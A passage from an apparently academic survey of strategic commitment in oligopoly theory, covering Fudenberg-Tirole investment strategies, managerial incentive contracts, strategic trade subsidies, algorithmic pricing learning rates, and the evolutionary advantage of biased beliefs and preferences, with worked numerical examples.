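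If the rival kept its price at $20.83, either investment would add $32.7 to firm 1's profit before the cost of the investment. But the machine gives firm 1 a reason to charge less, and the campaign gives it a reason to charge more.

| Investment | Firm 1's price | Rival's price | Gain to firm 1 if the rival stays put | Gain to firm 1 if the rival replies | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
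| None | 20.83 | 20.83 | – | – | 250.7 |
| Machine | 19.64 | 20.36 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 235.8 |
| Campaign | 22.02 | 21.31 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 266.0 |

If each investment costs $30, firm 1 should buy the campaign but not the machine, although both would be worth buying if the rival did not respond.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) classified such cases in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. An investment makes a firm "tough" if it changes the firm's later action in a way that harms the rival, and "soft" if the change helps the rival. The machine makes firm 1 tough and the campaign makes it soft. When the two externalities have the same sign, a firm that expects its rival to stay in the market should invest as follows.

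| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tough** | Overinvest (top dog) | Underinvest (puppy dog) |
| **Investment makes the firm soft** | Underinvest (lean and hungry look) | Overinvest (fat cat) |

A top dog is big and aggressive, like the firm that buys the machine in the quantity game. A puppy dog stays small to avoid provoking its rivals, which in the price game means not buying the machine. A fat cat is large but reluctant to fight, because cutting its price would lose it money on its existing customers. A firm with a "lean and hungry look", Caesar's description of Cassius in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, stays small because more investment would make it less aggressive.

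### Keeping a rival out

An incumbent that wants to deter entry cares about a different quantity, the entrant's total profit. The entrant stays out if that profit would not cover its cost of entering. As its own reply is already optimal, a small increase in K changes its profit at the rate

∂π2/∂x1 · dx1\*/dK

To deter entry, an incumbent should overinvest if investment makes it tough and underinvest if investment makes it soft. The slope of the best reply does not matter, so the rule is the same for strategic complements and substitutes. The puppy dog and fat cat strategies therefore apply only when the incumbent accommodates entry.

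The machine was a poor purchase when the rival in the price game was certain to be in the market, but it can be worth buying if it deters entry. Suppose the rival has not yet entered, and entry costs $240. If firm 1 doesn't buy the machine, the rival would earn $250.7 before the entry cost, so it enters. If firm 1 buys it, the rival would earn only $235.8, so it stays out. With no rival good on sale, firm 1 can sell 36 − 0.36x1 units at price x1. Its best price is $51.50, and it earns $817 after paying $30 for the machine.

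The campaign has the opposite effect. If entry costs $255, the rival would stay out without the campaign, but the campaign would raise its prospective profit to $266, so it would enter.

Fudenberg and Tirole's example of a fat cat is an incumbent that advertises before a rival arrives. In notes on their paper, Rasmusen (2001) points out a crucial unstated assumption, that the entrant's later advertising cannot reach customers the incumbent has already won. These locked-in customers shrink the entrant's market, but they also make the incumbent less willing to cut its price. If the second effect is larger, an incumbent that wants to keep the entrant out should advertise less.

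Bulow and colleagues point out that earlier studies of capacity always found a reason to hold excess capacity because they looked at the total profit of potential entrants. An established competitor responds to its marginal profit instead, so under strategic complements firms have a reason to underinvest in fixed costs.

### When a better market lowers a firm's profit

In the multimarket model of Bulow and colleagues, a firm's sales in another market serve as the commitment instead of an investment. Selling more in market 1 changes the firm's marginal cost in market 2, which changes what its competitors do there.

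In *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, Harks and von Falkenhausen (2016) restate their best-known example. Firm a is the only seller in market 1, where it can sell any quantity at a price of 50. It competes with firm b in market 2, where the price is 200 minus the two firms' total output. Each firm's cost of producing q units in total is q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. In equilibrium, firm a sells nothing in market 1, both firms sell 50 units in market 2 and each earns 3,750.

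The price in market 1 now rises to 55. Firm a starts selling there, and its marginal cost rises from 50 to 55. It therefore sells less in market 2, and firm b expands.

| | Price of 50 in market 1 | Price of 55, if firm b stays put | Price of 55, after firm b replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm a's sales in market 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Firm a's sales in market 2 | 50 | 47.5 | 47 |
| Firm b's sales in market 2 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
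| Firm a's profit | 3,750 | 3,768.75 | 3,721.5 |
| Firm b's profit | 3,750 | 3,875 | 3,901.5 |

The direct effect of the better price is a gain of 18.75, but the strategic effect is a loss of 47.25, because firm b's extra unit lowers the price of everything firm a sells in market 2. Firm a would be better off if it could publicly give up market 1. In Fudenberg and Tirole's terms, selling in market 1 makes firm a "soft" in market 2, where outputs are strategic substitutes, so it should adopt a "lean and hungry look".

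A government could make firm a give up market 1 by imposing a sales tax of 5 there, which would bring the price the firm receives back to 50. Firm a would sell nothing in that market and the tax would raise no revenue, but the firm's profit would return to 3,750 at firm b's expense.

The loss in the example is under 1 per cent. Harks and von Falkenhausen proved that when demand is linear and marginal costs never fall as output grows, a price increase can reduce a firm's profit by at most 6.25 per cent with two firms and 25 per cent with any number of firms. The bounds depend on linear demand. Harks and von Falkenhausen also give an example with a curved price function in which a favourable price shock eliminates a firm's profit.

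With strategic complements, the paradox occurs only if there are economies of scale across the two markets, according to the 2013 version of their paper. Selling more in market 1 then lowers the firm's marginal cost in market 2, so it cuts its price there and its rival does the same.

Bulow and colleagues found that the same logic applies when the two markets are two periods. If firms learn by producing, extra output today lowers a firm's cost tomorrow, as the machine does. That gives the firm a strategic reason to produce more today if tomorrow's actions are strategic substitutes, and less if they are strategic complements.

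### Paying managers for sales

An owner can shift the firm's best reply without buying anything, by changing what the manager is paid for. Vickers analysed such contracts in 1985. In the model of Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, each owner wants the highest profit and chooses a weight α. The manager then maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

A contract that puts weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue rewards the manager for revenue minus α times cost, so the manager acts as if each unit cost αc instead of c. An α below 1 rewards sales and makes the manager produce more or charge less, while an α above 1 penalises sales. Each manager learns the other's contract before choosing an output or price.

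In the quantity game with a unit cost of 0.5, suppose only owner 1 changes the contract. The best weight is 0.5, which makes the manager act as if units cost 0.25. The manager produces 1/2 and the rival 1/4, so owner 1 gets a leader's profit even though the managers choose quantities at the same time. If both owners choose their weights strategically, each sets 0.6, and each firm produces 0.40 and earns only 0.08.

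In the price game with a unit cost of $5, owners choose weights above 1. When both do so, each manager acts as if units cost $11.91 and charges $26.59.

| | Neither owner distorts | Only owner 1 does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity game: weight on profit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Quantity game: profits of firms 1 and 2 | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.125 and 0.0625 | 0.080 and 0.080 |
| Price game: weight on profit | 1 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
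| Price game: profits of firms 1 and 2 | 250.7 and 250.7 | 260.1 and 300.1 | 317.0 and 317.0 |

Under quantity competition, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma. If owner 2 returned to a weight of 1 while owner 1 kept 0.6, firm 2's profit would fall from 0.080 to 0.071, so neither owner returns to 1, even though both would gain if they did so together. Buyers benefit from the lower price. If costs differ, production also becomes more efficient because the low-cost firm's market share rises. Under price competition, both owners gain and buyers pay more. In 1987 Sklivas also concluded that these contracts bring quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

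Owners distort incentives only when they have a few rivals. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and Fershtman and Judd proved that under quantity competition the weight on profit approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

Fershtman and Judd also consider why an owner would not order the manager to produce a fixed quantity. If owner 1 did so, firm 2's contract could not influence firm 1's output, and owner 2 could do no better than choose the best response to that quantity. With no uncertainty, the ordinary Nash outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, and both owners prefer it to the outcome with sales bonuses. For this reason, Fershtman and Judd assume that owners write contracts before they know demand or costs, so managers need room to adjust. They add that the prediction is more convincing for price competition, where owners have no reason to avoid the contracts.

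Like the machine, the contracts must be visible and hard to undo. A manager who overestimated demand would produce more than the profit-maximising amount even without a contract.

#### How the result depends on timing and on the contracts allowed

The order of decisions also matters. Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly*, let one firm choose its output before the other. If firm 1 chooses both its contract and its output before firm 2 does anything, neither owner rewards sales, because firm 1 can already commit through its output and firm 2 can no longer influence that output. The firms then earn the usual leader's and follower's profits of 1/8 and 1/16.

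If both owners sign their managers' contracts before either firm produces, and firm 1 then produces first, firm 2 earns more. Firm 2's owner rewards its manager for sales, so firm 1's manager expects firm 2 to produce a lot and produces only 1/3, while firm 2 produces 1/2. Firm 1 earns 0.056 and firm 2 earns 0.083. If firm 1 also signs its contract before firm 2 does, it regains the advantage, earning 0.063 to firm 2's 0.047, but their combined profit is lower. Kim and Kwon found that the advantages are reversed under price competition.

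Fershtman and Judd allow pay to depend only on a firm's own profit and sales, partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) showed that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether both managers set prices, both set quantities, or one sets a price and the other a quantity. With linear demand and constant marginal cost, a contract based on the firm's own profit and its rival's gives owners enough control. The contrast between the two halves of the table therefore depends on the contracts that owners can write as well as on the slope of best replies. *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) found that the standard results may also fail when owners have to negotiate the bonus with their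 managers.

### Export subsidies and export taxes

A government can take the owner's role. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984), a working paper published in a journal the next year, explained why a country might gain by subsidising its exporters. In the standard version, one firm from each of two countries sells in a third country. The home government wants to maximise its firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

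In the quantity game, a subsidy of 0.25 per unit leads the home firm to produce 1/2 and the foreign firm to cut back to 1/4. The home firm earns 0.25 including the subsidy, which costs taxpayers 0.125. The country is left with 0.125, compared with 0.111 without a subsidy. The subsidy only moves money within the country, so the net gain comes from the foreign firm's cut in output. If both governments subsidise, each pays 0.20 per unit, each firm produces 0.40 and each country is left with 0.08. Outputs and profits net of the subsidy are the same as when both owners reward sales, and only the buyers in the third country gain.

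*Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) showed that the recommendation usually reverses when firms compete in prices. The home government should then tax exports, which raises the home firm's price and leads the foreign firm to raise its own. In the price game with a unit cost of $5, the best tax is $6.26 per unit, which raises the home country's total from $250.7 to $260.1. Of that total, the firm keeps only $176.9 after tax and the treasury receives the rest, so the firm would oppose the tax unless the government returned the money.

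Eaton and Grossman explained both results by comparing how foreign firms actually respond to the home firm with how the home firm expects them to respond. From the country's point of view, a firm produces too little if it treats its rival's output as fixed, because it ignores that the rival would respond to higher output by cutting its own, and it charges too little if it treats its rival's price as fixed. If the home firm's expectations are correct and all output is exported, free trade is the best policy. Likewise, the leader's owner in Kim and Kwon's model has no reason to distort the manager's incentives.

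A government that does not know how the firms compete may subsidize when it should tax, or tax when it should subsidize. The following figures give the home country's total after subtracting subsidies or adding tax revenue, using the same demand and the $5 unit cost for both kinds of competition.

| Home government's policy | If firms compete in quantities | If firms compete in prices |
|---|---|---|
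| No intervention | 414.4 | 250.7 |
| Subsidy of $13.41 per unit (best under quantity competition) | 430.0 | 166.9 |
| Tax of $6.26 per unit (best under price competition) | 396.5 | 260.1 |

The subsidy gains $15.6 if the firms compete on quantity, as the government assumes, and loses $83.8 if they do not. The full subsidy is therefore worth the risk only if the government is at least 84 per cent sure of quantity competition. Even a very small subsidy raises the expected total only if the probability of quantity competition is above 56 per cent. At even odds, doing nothing is better than either full policy. The exact percentages are specific to this example, but a policy with the wrong sign loses more than one with the right sign gains, because the direct loss grows with the square of the policy's size while the strategic effect changes direction.

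Hashimzade and Sun (2026) note in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* that World Trade Organization rules prohibit direct export subsidies, so much of the later literature studies subsidies for research and development. These can also commit a firm to a larger output by lowering its costs. Governments now support some industries on a large scale. The US CHIPS and Science Act alone allocates $52.7 billion to semiconductors.

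In Hashimzade and Sun's model, firms compete in quantities and each buyer's purchase makes the good more valuable to other buyers. The home country, where all the buyers live, may also tax the foreign firm's sales. Both governments subsidise research in equilibrium, and a subsidy by one increases the other's incentive to subsidise. When the benefit to other buyers is small, the two countries together lose from this competition. When the benefit is large and the goods are weak substitutes or complements, both can gain, because the subsidies correct a market failure in which buyers purchase too little. Brander and Spencer's argument does not involve this market failure.

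### Choosing how fast a pricing algorithm learns

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied a commitment that affects only how fast a firm reaches equilibrium. Two firms leave their pricing to algorithms. Each algorithm chooses between a high and a low price, and gradually changes its probability of choosing the high one in whichever direction raises current profit. The probability changes faster when the gain is larger, and in proportion to a learning rate that the firm sets once at the start to maximise its discounted profit over the whole path.

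In their example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-price firm earns 9 and the other −3. The low price is always better, so both algorithms eventually reach it at any positive learning rate. Because neither firm's best reply ever changes, as in the dollar game of Cooperate and Deviate, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues classify the game by how much a firm gains from the low price. It gains 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price rival. The actions are strategic complements in the sense that the low price is more attractive when the rival also uses it. The difference between the two gains matters because the algorithms respond to their size.

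If x is firm 1's probability of charging the high price, firm 2's probability falls at the rate

γ2 · (2 − x)/2

where γ2 is firm 2's learning rate. Firm 2's algorithm therefore moves twice as fast when firm 1 always charges the low price as when it always charges the high one. Faster learning helps firm 1 directly, since the low price earns more at every moment, but it also brings forward the rival's price cut. Suppose both firms start with a 90 per cent probability of the high price, the discount rate is 1 and firm 2's learning rate is 1. Firm 1's best learning rate is then about 0.908.

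With the same starting point, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose a rate of about 0.479. The high price then disappears after 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both rates were 1, and each firm's discounted profit is about 4.3 rather than the 2.5 it would earn at a rate of 1. Choosing a slow algorithm resembles the "puppy dog" strategy, since the firm limits its speed to avoid provoking a price cut.

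Under strategic substitutes, a firm gains more from charging the low price when its rival charges the high one. The dollar game is an example, since deviating gains $2 against a player who cooperates and $1 against one who deviates. Faster learning by one firm now slows the other down, so the direct and strategic effects both favour learning faster. Each firm always wants to learn faster, so an equilibrium exists only if there is a maximum rate, which both firms then choose.

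Complements do not guarantee slow learning. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with finite rates exists for some starting points if a firm loses enough when its rival switches to the low price. In those equilibria, the learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower algorithms. Weaker complementarity can raise or lower the equilibrium rate, depending on the size of the loss from the rival's switch.

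The model has only two prices, one of which is always better, whereas in the price game a firm's best price rises with its rival's, and the algorithms would pass through a range of prices. The model also takes the initial high prices as given, although a firm that chooses a learning rate could presumably choose a starting price as well. Slow learning is an advantage only on the way to equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report that near any stable equilibrium, firms always prefer to learn faster.

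## Can biased beliefs and preferences outperform payoff maximisation?

A contract that rewards sales gives a manager a reason to produce more than the profit-maximising amount. A manager who overestimates demand, or who enjoys seeing a competitor lose money, will do the same without such a contract. If rivals respond by cutting back, the firm may earn more than it would under a manager who made no mistakes and cared only about profit.

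A player's material payoff is what it actually earns, which may differ from what a biased player believes it earns or tries to maximise. A bias can raise the material payoff of the player who has it, and economists have used this strategic advantage to explain why altruism, spite, overconfidence and wishful thinking persist.

### Biases first, actions second

The usual method has two stages. Each player first acquires a bias, which may be a false belief or a preference for something other than its material payoff. The players then play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it, each choosing a best reply given its own bias. These actions determine the material payoffs, and biases that bring higher material payoffs become more common. Güth and Yaari introduced the method in 1992, and it became known as the indirect evolutionary approach because selection affects actions only through preferences.

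Biases can spread or die out without anyone choosing them deliberately, because successful people may have more children or more imitators, and a firm may dismiss an analyst after a bad year. Biases are in equilibrium when no player would earn a higher material payoff with a different bias. The mathematics is the same as for owners who choose their managers' contracts.

Whether a bias spreads depends on which players' payoffs are compared. Heifetz and colleagues assume two large populations, one for each role in the game. In their model, a bias spreads if players who have it earn more than players in the same role with other biases, even if they earn less than their opponents. In the price game, a firm that commits to a higher price gains less than its rival. If firms copied whichever competitor in their market earned most, they would copy the rival, and the higher price would disappear.

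### Why unbiased players do not take over

Suppose everyone is unbiased, and a few players in role 1 acquire a small bias τ. Their opponents see the bias and adjust their play. As with any small committed deviation, the direct loss is roughly proportional to the square of τ, but Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost any game the strategic effect of the opponents' adjustment is roughly proportional to τ itself. A small bias in one of the two directions therefore earns more than no bias. Players with that bias become more common, so the population cannot settle at zero bias.

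For example, suppose firm 1 in the quantity game overestimates the market price by 0.02 at every level of output. If its rival kept producing 1/3, firm 1 would produce 0.343 and lose 0.0001 through its mistake. But the rival cuts back to 0.327, firm 1 produces 0.347, and its profit rises by 0.0021.

The theorem shows that some bias survives, but not which one. For that, Heifetz and colleagues use an example in which player 1's material payoff is x1(a − x1 − b·x2), with b between −1 and 1, and each player may overestimate or underestimate a. Actions are strategic substitutes if b is positive and strategic complements if it is negative. Over time everyone comes to overestimate a by

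τ = a·b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

This is positive whatever the sign of b, so overconfidence spreads in both kinds of game. In the price game, where a = 20 and b = −0.8, each firm overestimates a by 7.27, charges $22.73 and earns 351.2, compared with 277.8 in the Nash equilibrium. The quantity game, where a = 1 and b = 1, lies just outside the range, but the same formula gives a bias of 0.20. Each firm produces 0.40 and earns 0.08, less than the 0.111 that two unbiased firms would earn. Selection favours a bias because it raises the payoff of the player who has it, even when all players would earn more if none of them had it.

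The theorem requires that actions be continuous and that the equilibrium not lie at the limits of their range. In the dollar game of Cooperate and Deviate, a slight taste for cooperation doesn't change a player's choice, so players with and without it earn the same. A large bias can still matter. Heifetz and colleagues cite 1998 work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who found that unbiased preferences are not stable in games such as the prisoner's dilemma if players can observe each other's preferences.

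### When altruism pays and when spite pays

Suppose player 1 maximises π1 + w·π2, where π1 and π2 are material payoffs and w is positive if player 1 is altruistic and negative if it is spiteful. Altruism moves player 1's action in the direction that helps player 2. When the two externalities have the same sign, a small move in that direction raises player 1's own material payoff under strategic complements and lowers it under strategic substitutes. Player 1 therefore benefits materially from a little altruism in the price and arms games and from a little spite in the quantity and public-good games.

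In the quantity game, the best reply of a firm with weight w is (1 − (1 + w)x2)/2. Against a selfish rival, the most profitable weight is −1. The firm then cares only about the difference between the two profits, produces 1/2 whatever its rival does, and earns a leader's profit. In the price game, the most profitable weight against a selfish rival is about +0.45. The last column of the table gives the weights at which neither firm would earn more with a different weight.

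| | Both selfish | Only firm 1 has the best weight | Both have equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity game: weight on rival's profit | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Quantity game: profits of firms 1 and 2 | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.125 and 0.0625 | 0.094 and 0.094 |
| Price game: weight on rival's profit | 0 | +0.45 | +2/3 |
| Price game: profits of firms 1 and 2 | 277.8 and 277.8 | 288.2 and 332.5 | 420 and 420 |

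Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compared the success of altruistic and selfish players and found that the outcome depends on whether their actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, found that spiteful preferences are stable for a large set of parameters when the material payoff is quadratic.

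Possajennikov also points out that the slope of best replies depends on the preferences that evolve. In the price game, the slope is 0.4(1 + w), which rises from 0.4 for selfish firms to 0.67 at the equilibrium weights. Each altruistic firm therefore responds more strongly when its rival raises its price, which is why mutual altruism leads to a price of $30, while mutual overconfidence leads to only $22.73. In the quantity game, spite flattens the slope from −1/2 to −1/3 at the equilibrium weights, so each firm has less to gain by expanding. Spiteful firms produce 0.375 each, compared with 0.40 for overconfident firms.

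A group may benefit from altruism that its members have no individual reason to keep. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows that if everyone in a group becomes more altruistic, the group's payoff can fall only at unstable equilibria. In the quantity game, two firms with altruism weights of +1/3 would each produce 0.30 and earn 0.12. But if one became selfish, it would earn 0.141 and the other would earn 0.094. Mutual altruism helps both firms under substitutes as well as complements, but under substitutes selection removes it.

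### Wishful thinking and pessimism

False beliefs about the other player's action can have the same effect as unusual preferences. In Heller and Winter's model, each player has a belief function that maps the other player's actual action to a perceived one, and plays a best reply to the perceived action. The perceived action must never fall when the actual action rises. In a biased-belief equilibrium, neither player could earn a higher material payoff with a different belief function.

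A player is a wishful thinker if it believes that its rival is acting more favourably than it is. In the quantity game, a wishful firm believes that its rival produces less than it does. A firm that always believes its rival will produce nothing produces 1/2 and earns a leader's profit, although its belief is wrong. In the price game, a wishful firm believes that its rival charges more than it does, so it charges more itself, and the rival then raises its price too.

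Heller and Winter find wishful thinking under both strategic complements and strategic substitutes. The signs explain why. Player 1 should shift its action in the direction given by the externality on player 1 times the slope of player 2's best reply. A false belief moves player 1's action by way of the slope of player 1's own best reply. The useful error in belief therefore has the sign of

externality on player 1 × slope of player 2's best reply × slope of player 1's best reply

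If both best replies slope up or both slope down, the product of their slopes is positive and the useful error has the same sign as the externality, which makes it wishful thinking. If one slopes up and the other down, the useful error is pessimism.

The earlier contest between a favourite and an underdog, with unit costs of 1 and 2, is a case of this kind. Either player can gain by overestimating the other's effort. If the favourite believes that the underdog will exert an effort of 0.16, it exerts 0.24 instead of 0.222. The underdog then cuts its effort from 0.111 to 0.106, and the favourite's expected payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.453. If the underdog is the one who overestimates, expecting an effort of 0.32, it reduces its own effort to 0.08, which was a profitable commitment in the earlier example.

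Whether two wishful thinkers do well depends on the game. If each firm in the quantity game believes that its rival produces 0.20 less than it actually does, each produces 0.40 and earns 0.08. In the price game, shared optimism raises both firms' profits. Optimism there works like a public good, since the more optimistic firm charges more and earns less than its rival, whereas in the quantity game it earns more.

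Heller and Winter show that optimism can double profits in a price game where each firm earns 1/2 at the Nash price of 1. Both firms can charge 2 and earn 1 if each believes that the other is charging 3. Their beliefs are unusual in that they overreact when the rival cuts its price below 2 but ignore a rise above 2. When the rival charges anything from 0.5 to 2, a firm's beliefs lead it to charge the same price. When the rival charges more than 2, the firm stays at 2. A firm that cut its price to 1.5 would earn 1.125 if its rival stayed at 2, but the rival matches the cut, so the firm earns 0.75. A firm that raises its price above 2 loses customers because the rival doesn't follow.

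Because belief functions can take so many shapes, the theory predicts the direction of a bias much better than its size. Even Nash play is possible if each firm in the quantity game is convinced that its rival will produce 1/3 and ignores any sign that it will not. That belief is correct, and a rival cannot exploit a firm that never responds. Two firms with accurate and responsive beliefs would not be in equilibrium, since either could gain by stubbornly producing 1/2. Beliefs do not affect the choice of a player with a dominant action, so biased beliefs cannot produce cooperation in the dollar game.

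Heller and Winter expect wishful thinking to be more common than pessimism, because best replies with opposite slopes are rarer in economic life. They cite experiments in which people tend to be wishful thinkers. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people may be optimistic for reasons unrelated to influencing a rival.

### Analysts who underestimate price sensitivity

Berman and Heller give an example of how a profitable bias might arise and survive. The managers of the two firms in the price game do not know their demand. Each hires an analyst, who asks the staff to offer a discount on some days and compares sales on those days with sales on the others. The staff prefer to run discounts on quiet days, when they have time to change the price labels.

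Suppose the discount is $5, and bad weather brings one fewer customer on quiet days while good weather brings one more on busy days. The discount attracts five more customers, but the discount days would have had two fewer than the other days without it, so the observed difference is only three. A naive analyst who doesn't correct for the weather concludes that each dollar on the price drives away 0.6 customers instead of 1.

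The firm then raises its price until the estimated loss of customers outweighs the gain from charging more. With the true sensitivity of 1, it would stop when the number of units it sells equals its price in dollars, but with an estimate of 0.6, it continues until sales fall to 0.6 times the price. If only firm 1 has a naive analyst, its perceived best reply is 12.5 + 0.5x2 instead of 10 + 0.4x2.

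The table gives the resulting prices and profits, along with those for the version of the game with complementary goods, in which 0.8 becomes −0.8. (Berman and Heller report the profits for substitute goods as 277, 287, 351 and 375.)

| | Neither firm biased | Only firm 1 biased | Both biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute goods: prices | 16.67 and 16.67 | 21.88 and 18.75 | 25 and 25 |
| Substitute goods: profits | 277.8 and 277.8 | 287.1 and 351.6 | 375 and 375 |
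| Complementary goods: prices | 7.14 and 7.14 | 9.38 and 6.25 | 8.33 and 8.33 |
| Complementary goods: profits | 51.0 and 51.0 | 52.7 and 39.1 | 41.7 and 41.7 |

With substitute goods, where prices are strategic complements, a firm earns more with a naive analyst whatever its rival does. It earns 287.1 instead of 277.8 against an unbiased rival and 375 instead of 351.6 against a biased one. The same is true with complementary goods, where prices are strategic substitutes, but the two firms together end up worse off than if neither were biased.

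The bias of 0.6 matches the number of customers a firm loses per dollar of price increase once its rival has responded. When both firms are biased, a firm that raises its price by a dollar can expect its rival to raise its own by 50 cents. The firm loses one customer because of its own increase and regains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 because of its rival's, a net loss of 0.6. The naive analyst's estimate is therefore wrong for demand at a fixed rival price but correct for a firm that takes its rival's response into account. Berman and Heller prove more generally that at an equilibrium of biases, every firm does what a fully informed leader would do against its biased rivals.

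#### Why the firms do not correct the mistake

A firm that tested its price again with the same method would find the same sensitivity and conclude that its price was right. Suppose it nevertheless cut its price from 25 to 20, the true best reply. Its profit would rise from 375 to 400 at first. The rival would then cut its price to 22.5, and the firm's profit would fall to 360. A manager who judged the new price by the year's results would go back to the old one.

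#### When the bias helps both firms

Berman and Heller prove that under strategic complements, an equilibrium of biases gives every firm a higher profit than some Nash equilibrium. Suppose two firms are at the biased equilibrium, and firm 1 goes back to its Nash price. Its biased rival lowers its price too, but not all the way to the Nash level, so firm 1 earns more than in the Nash equilibrium. Firm 1's biased price earns it at least as much as going back to the Nash price, since the biased price is the one a leader would choose. Under strategic substitutes, when all firms are alike and choose the same action, each earns less than in the Nash equilibrium. With more than two firms, the results for substitutes also require that rivals' later replies do not reverse their first ones.

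As with managers' contracts, a monopolist gains nothing from the bias. In symmetric markets, the bias is strongest with two firms and weakens as more firms enter.

The model also predicts that firms overestimate how well their advertisements work. Berman and Heller cite studies in which firms' advertising budgets and prices fit these errors. Prices alone cannot distinguish their account from one in which owners pay managers to discourage sales, because both lead to the same prices. Under such a contract, the firm estimates demand correctly but rewards something other than profit, whereas under naive analytics it rewards profit but gets demand wrong. Berman and Heller consider naive analytics closer to what firms do. But a firm may also get demand wrong simply because demand is hard to measure. Showing that the mistake persists because of its strategic advantage would require evidence that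 it is less common where a firm has no rivals to influence.

### Treating a range of payoffs as equal

In the models so far, biased players under strategic substitutes treat each other worse than they would if they played their true best replies. Halpern, Heller and Winter reach a different conclusion in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*. Players in their model may treat a range of payoffs as equally good, but they never prefer a lower payoff to a higher one. For example, a person might see every salary above some level as equally good.

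Suppose both players in the dollar game regard $4 and $6 as equally good. Neither has a reason to leave mutual cooperation, which pays each of them $4. If one player starts to prefer $6 and deviates, the other gets $1, which is not good enough, so it deviates too and both get $2. Neither player can gain by having different preferences, so cooperation survives. False beliefs about the other player could never produce cooperation in this game.

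The quantity game works the same way. Suppose each firm produces 1/4, earns 1/8 and regards any higher profit as no better. Firm 1 could earn 0.141 by producing 0.375, but its preferences give it no reason to. If it did, firm 2's profit would fall to 0.094. Because that is below 1/8, firm 2 would raise its output to 0.3125, leaving firm 1 with 0.117. No output earns firm 1 more than 1/8 against a rival that best-replies, so firm 1 cannot gain by changing its preferences.

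Two firms with coarse preferences can support any equal output from 1/4 to the Nash output of 1/3. If neither firm plays its true best reply, each must produce less than that reply, which helps its rival. If only one firm departs from its best reply, it must produce more, which harms its rival. For instance, a firm that is indifferent between all profit levels has no reason to change its output from 1/2, and its rival's best reply is 1/4. Under strategic complements, departures help the other player in both cases.

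#### Which assumption makes the difference

Suppose both firms produce 0.40, although the true best reply to 0.40 is 0.30, and firm 2 tries cutting its output slightly toward that level, to 0.38. If firm 1 overestimates the market price by 0.20, its perceived best reply rises to 0.41. Firm 2's profit then falls slightly, from 0.0800 to 0.0798, so it has no reason to make the cut. But firm 1 also earns less by producing 0.41 than by staying at 0.40 (0.086 instead of 0.088).

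A firm with coarse preferences never makes such a move. It may be indifferent between two profits, but it regards a change as an improvement only if the change raises its actual profit. Firm 1 is already producing too much, so it will stay at 0.40 or cut back. Firm 2 then earns at least 0.0836 after its step, so the two firms cannot both keep overproducing. If firm 2 is already at its true best reply, it has no profitable small step to take and this argument fails, so a single firm can still overproduce.

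Indifference is the other assumption that matters, because it allows a firm to restrict its output without cutting it further when its rival expands. Two altruistic firms, each of which cares as much about its rival's profit as about its own, can also produce 1/4 each. But if one becomes selfish and produces 0.375, the altruist cuts its output to 0.125, and the selfish firm earns 0.1875. A firm with coarse preferences restricts its output only while its own profit is satisfactory and fights back when it is not.

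*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* also assumes that, after a player's preferences change, players move only in steps that raise their payoff as they see it. Without this assumption, an indifferent player could punish any change by flooding the market, and almost any outcome would be possible. Even with it, the Nash equilibrium remains a possible outcome, and the prediction for substitutes depends on whether one firm or both have coarse preferences. The prediction for complements is firmer, because every outcome is at least as good for both players as the worst Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with the greater cooperation that Potters and Suetens found under complements in the laboratory, but so are other explanations of cooperation.

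### What rivals must be able to see

A bias gives a player a strategic advantage only if rivals respond to it. If rivals cannot tell a biased player from an unbiased one, they act the same way towards both, and the biased player replies less well to those actions. Ok and Vega-Redondo in 2001, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in 2007, built this argument into models of evolving preferences and found that selection favours self-interested play when preferences are private. Possajennikov likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information, although spite does well when players know each other's preferences.

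The argument also works against a whole population of biased players. Suppose all firms in the quantity game produce 0.40 because they are overconfident. A firm that corrected its beliefs would produce 0.30 and earn 0.09 instead of 0.08, because its rivals would not notice and would stay at 0.40. Accurate beliefs would spread until play reached the Nash equilibrium.

#### Partial observation

Suppose a player notices with probability p that its opponent's bias has changed, and otherwise carries on as before. In the dollar game, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets $6 if the other player doesn't notice and $2 if it does. Mutual cooperation pays each player $4, so it survives only if p is at least one-half.

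Any outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium has a similar threshold. At least one player could gain δ by switching to its true best reply if nobody noticed. If somebody does notice, the player can lose at most the difference between its highest and lowest possible payoffs. When p is smaller than δ divided by that difference, switching raises the player's average payoff. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* uses this to show that coarse preferences cannot support a given non-Nash outcome if observation is too unlikely.

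Small biases are harder to remove. Take a firm in the quantity game that stubbornly believes its rival will produce some fixed amount less than 1/3, and suppose that the unbiased rival notices with probability p. If the firm's output is h above 1/3, its expected profit changes by

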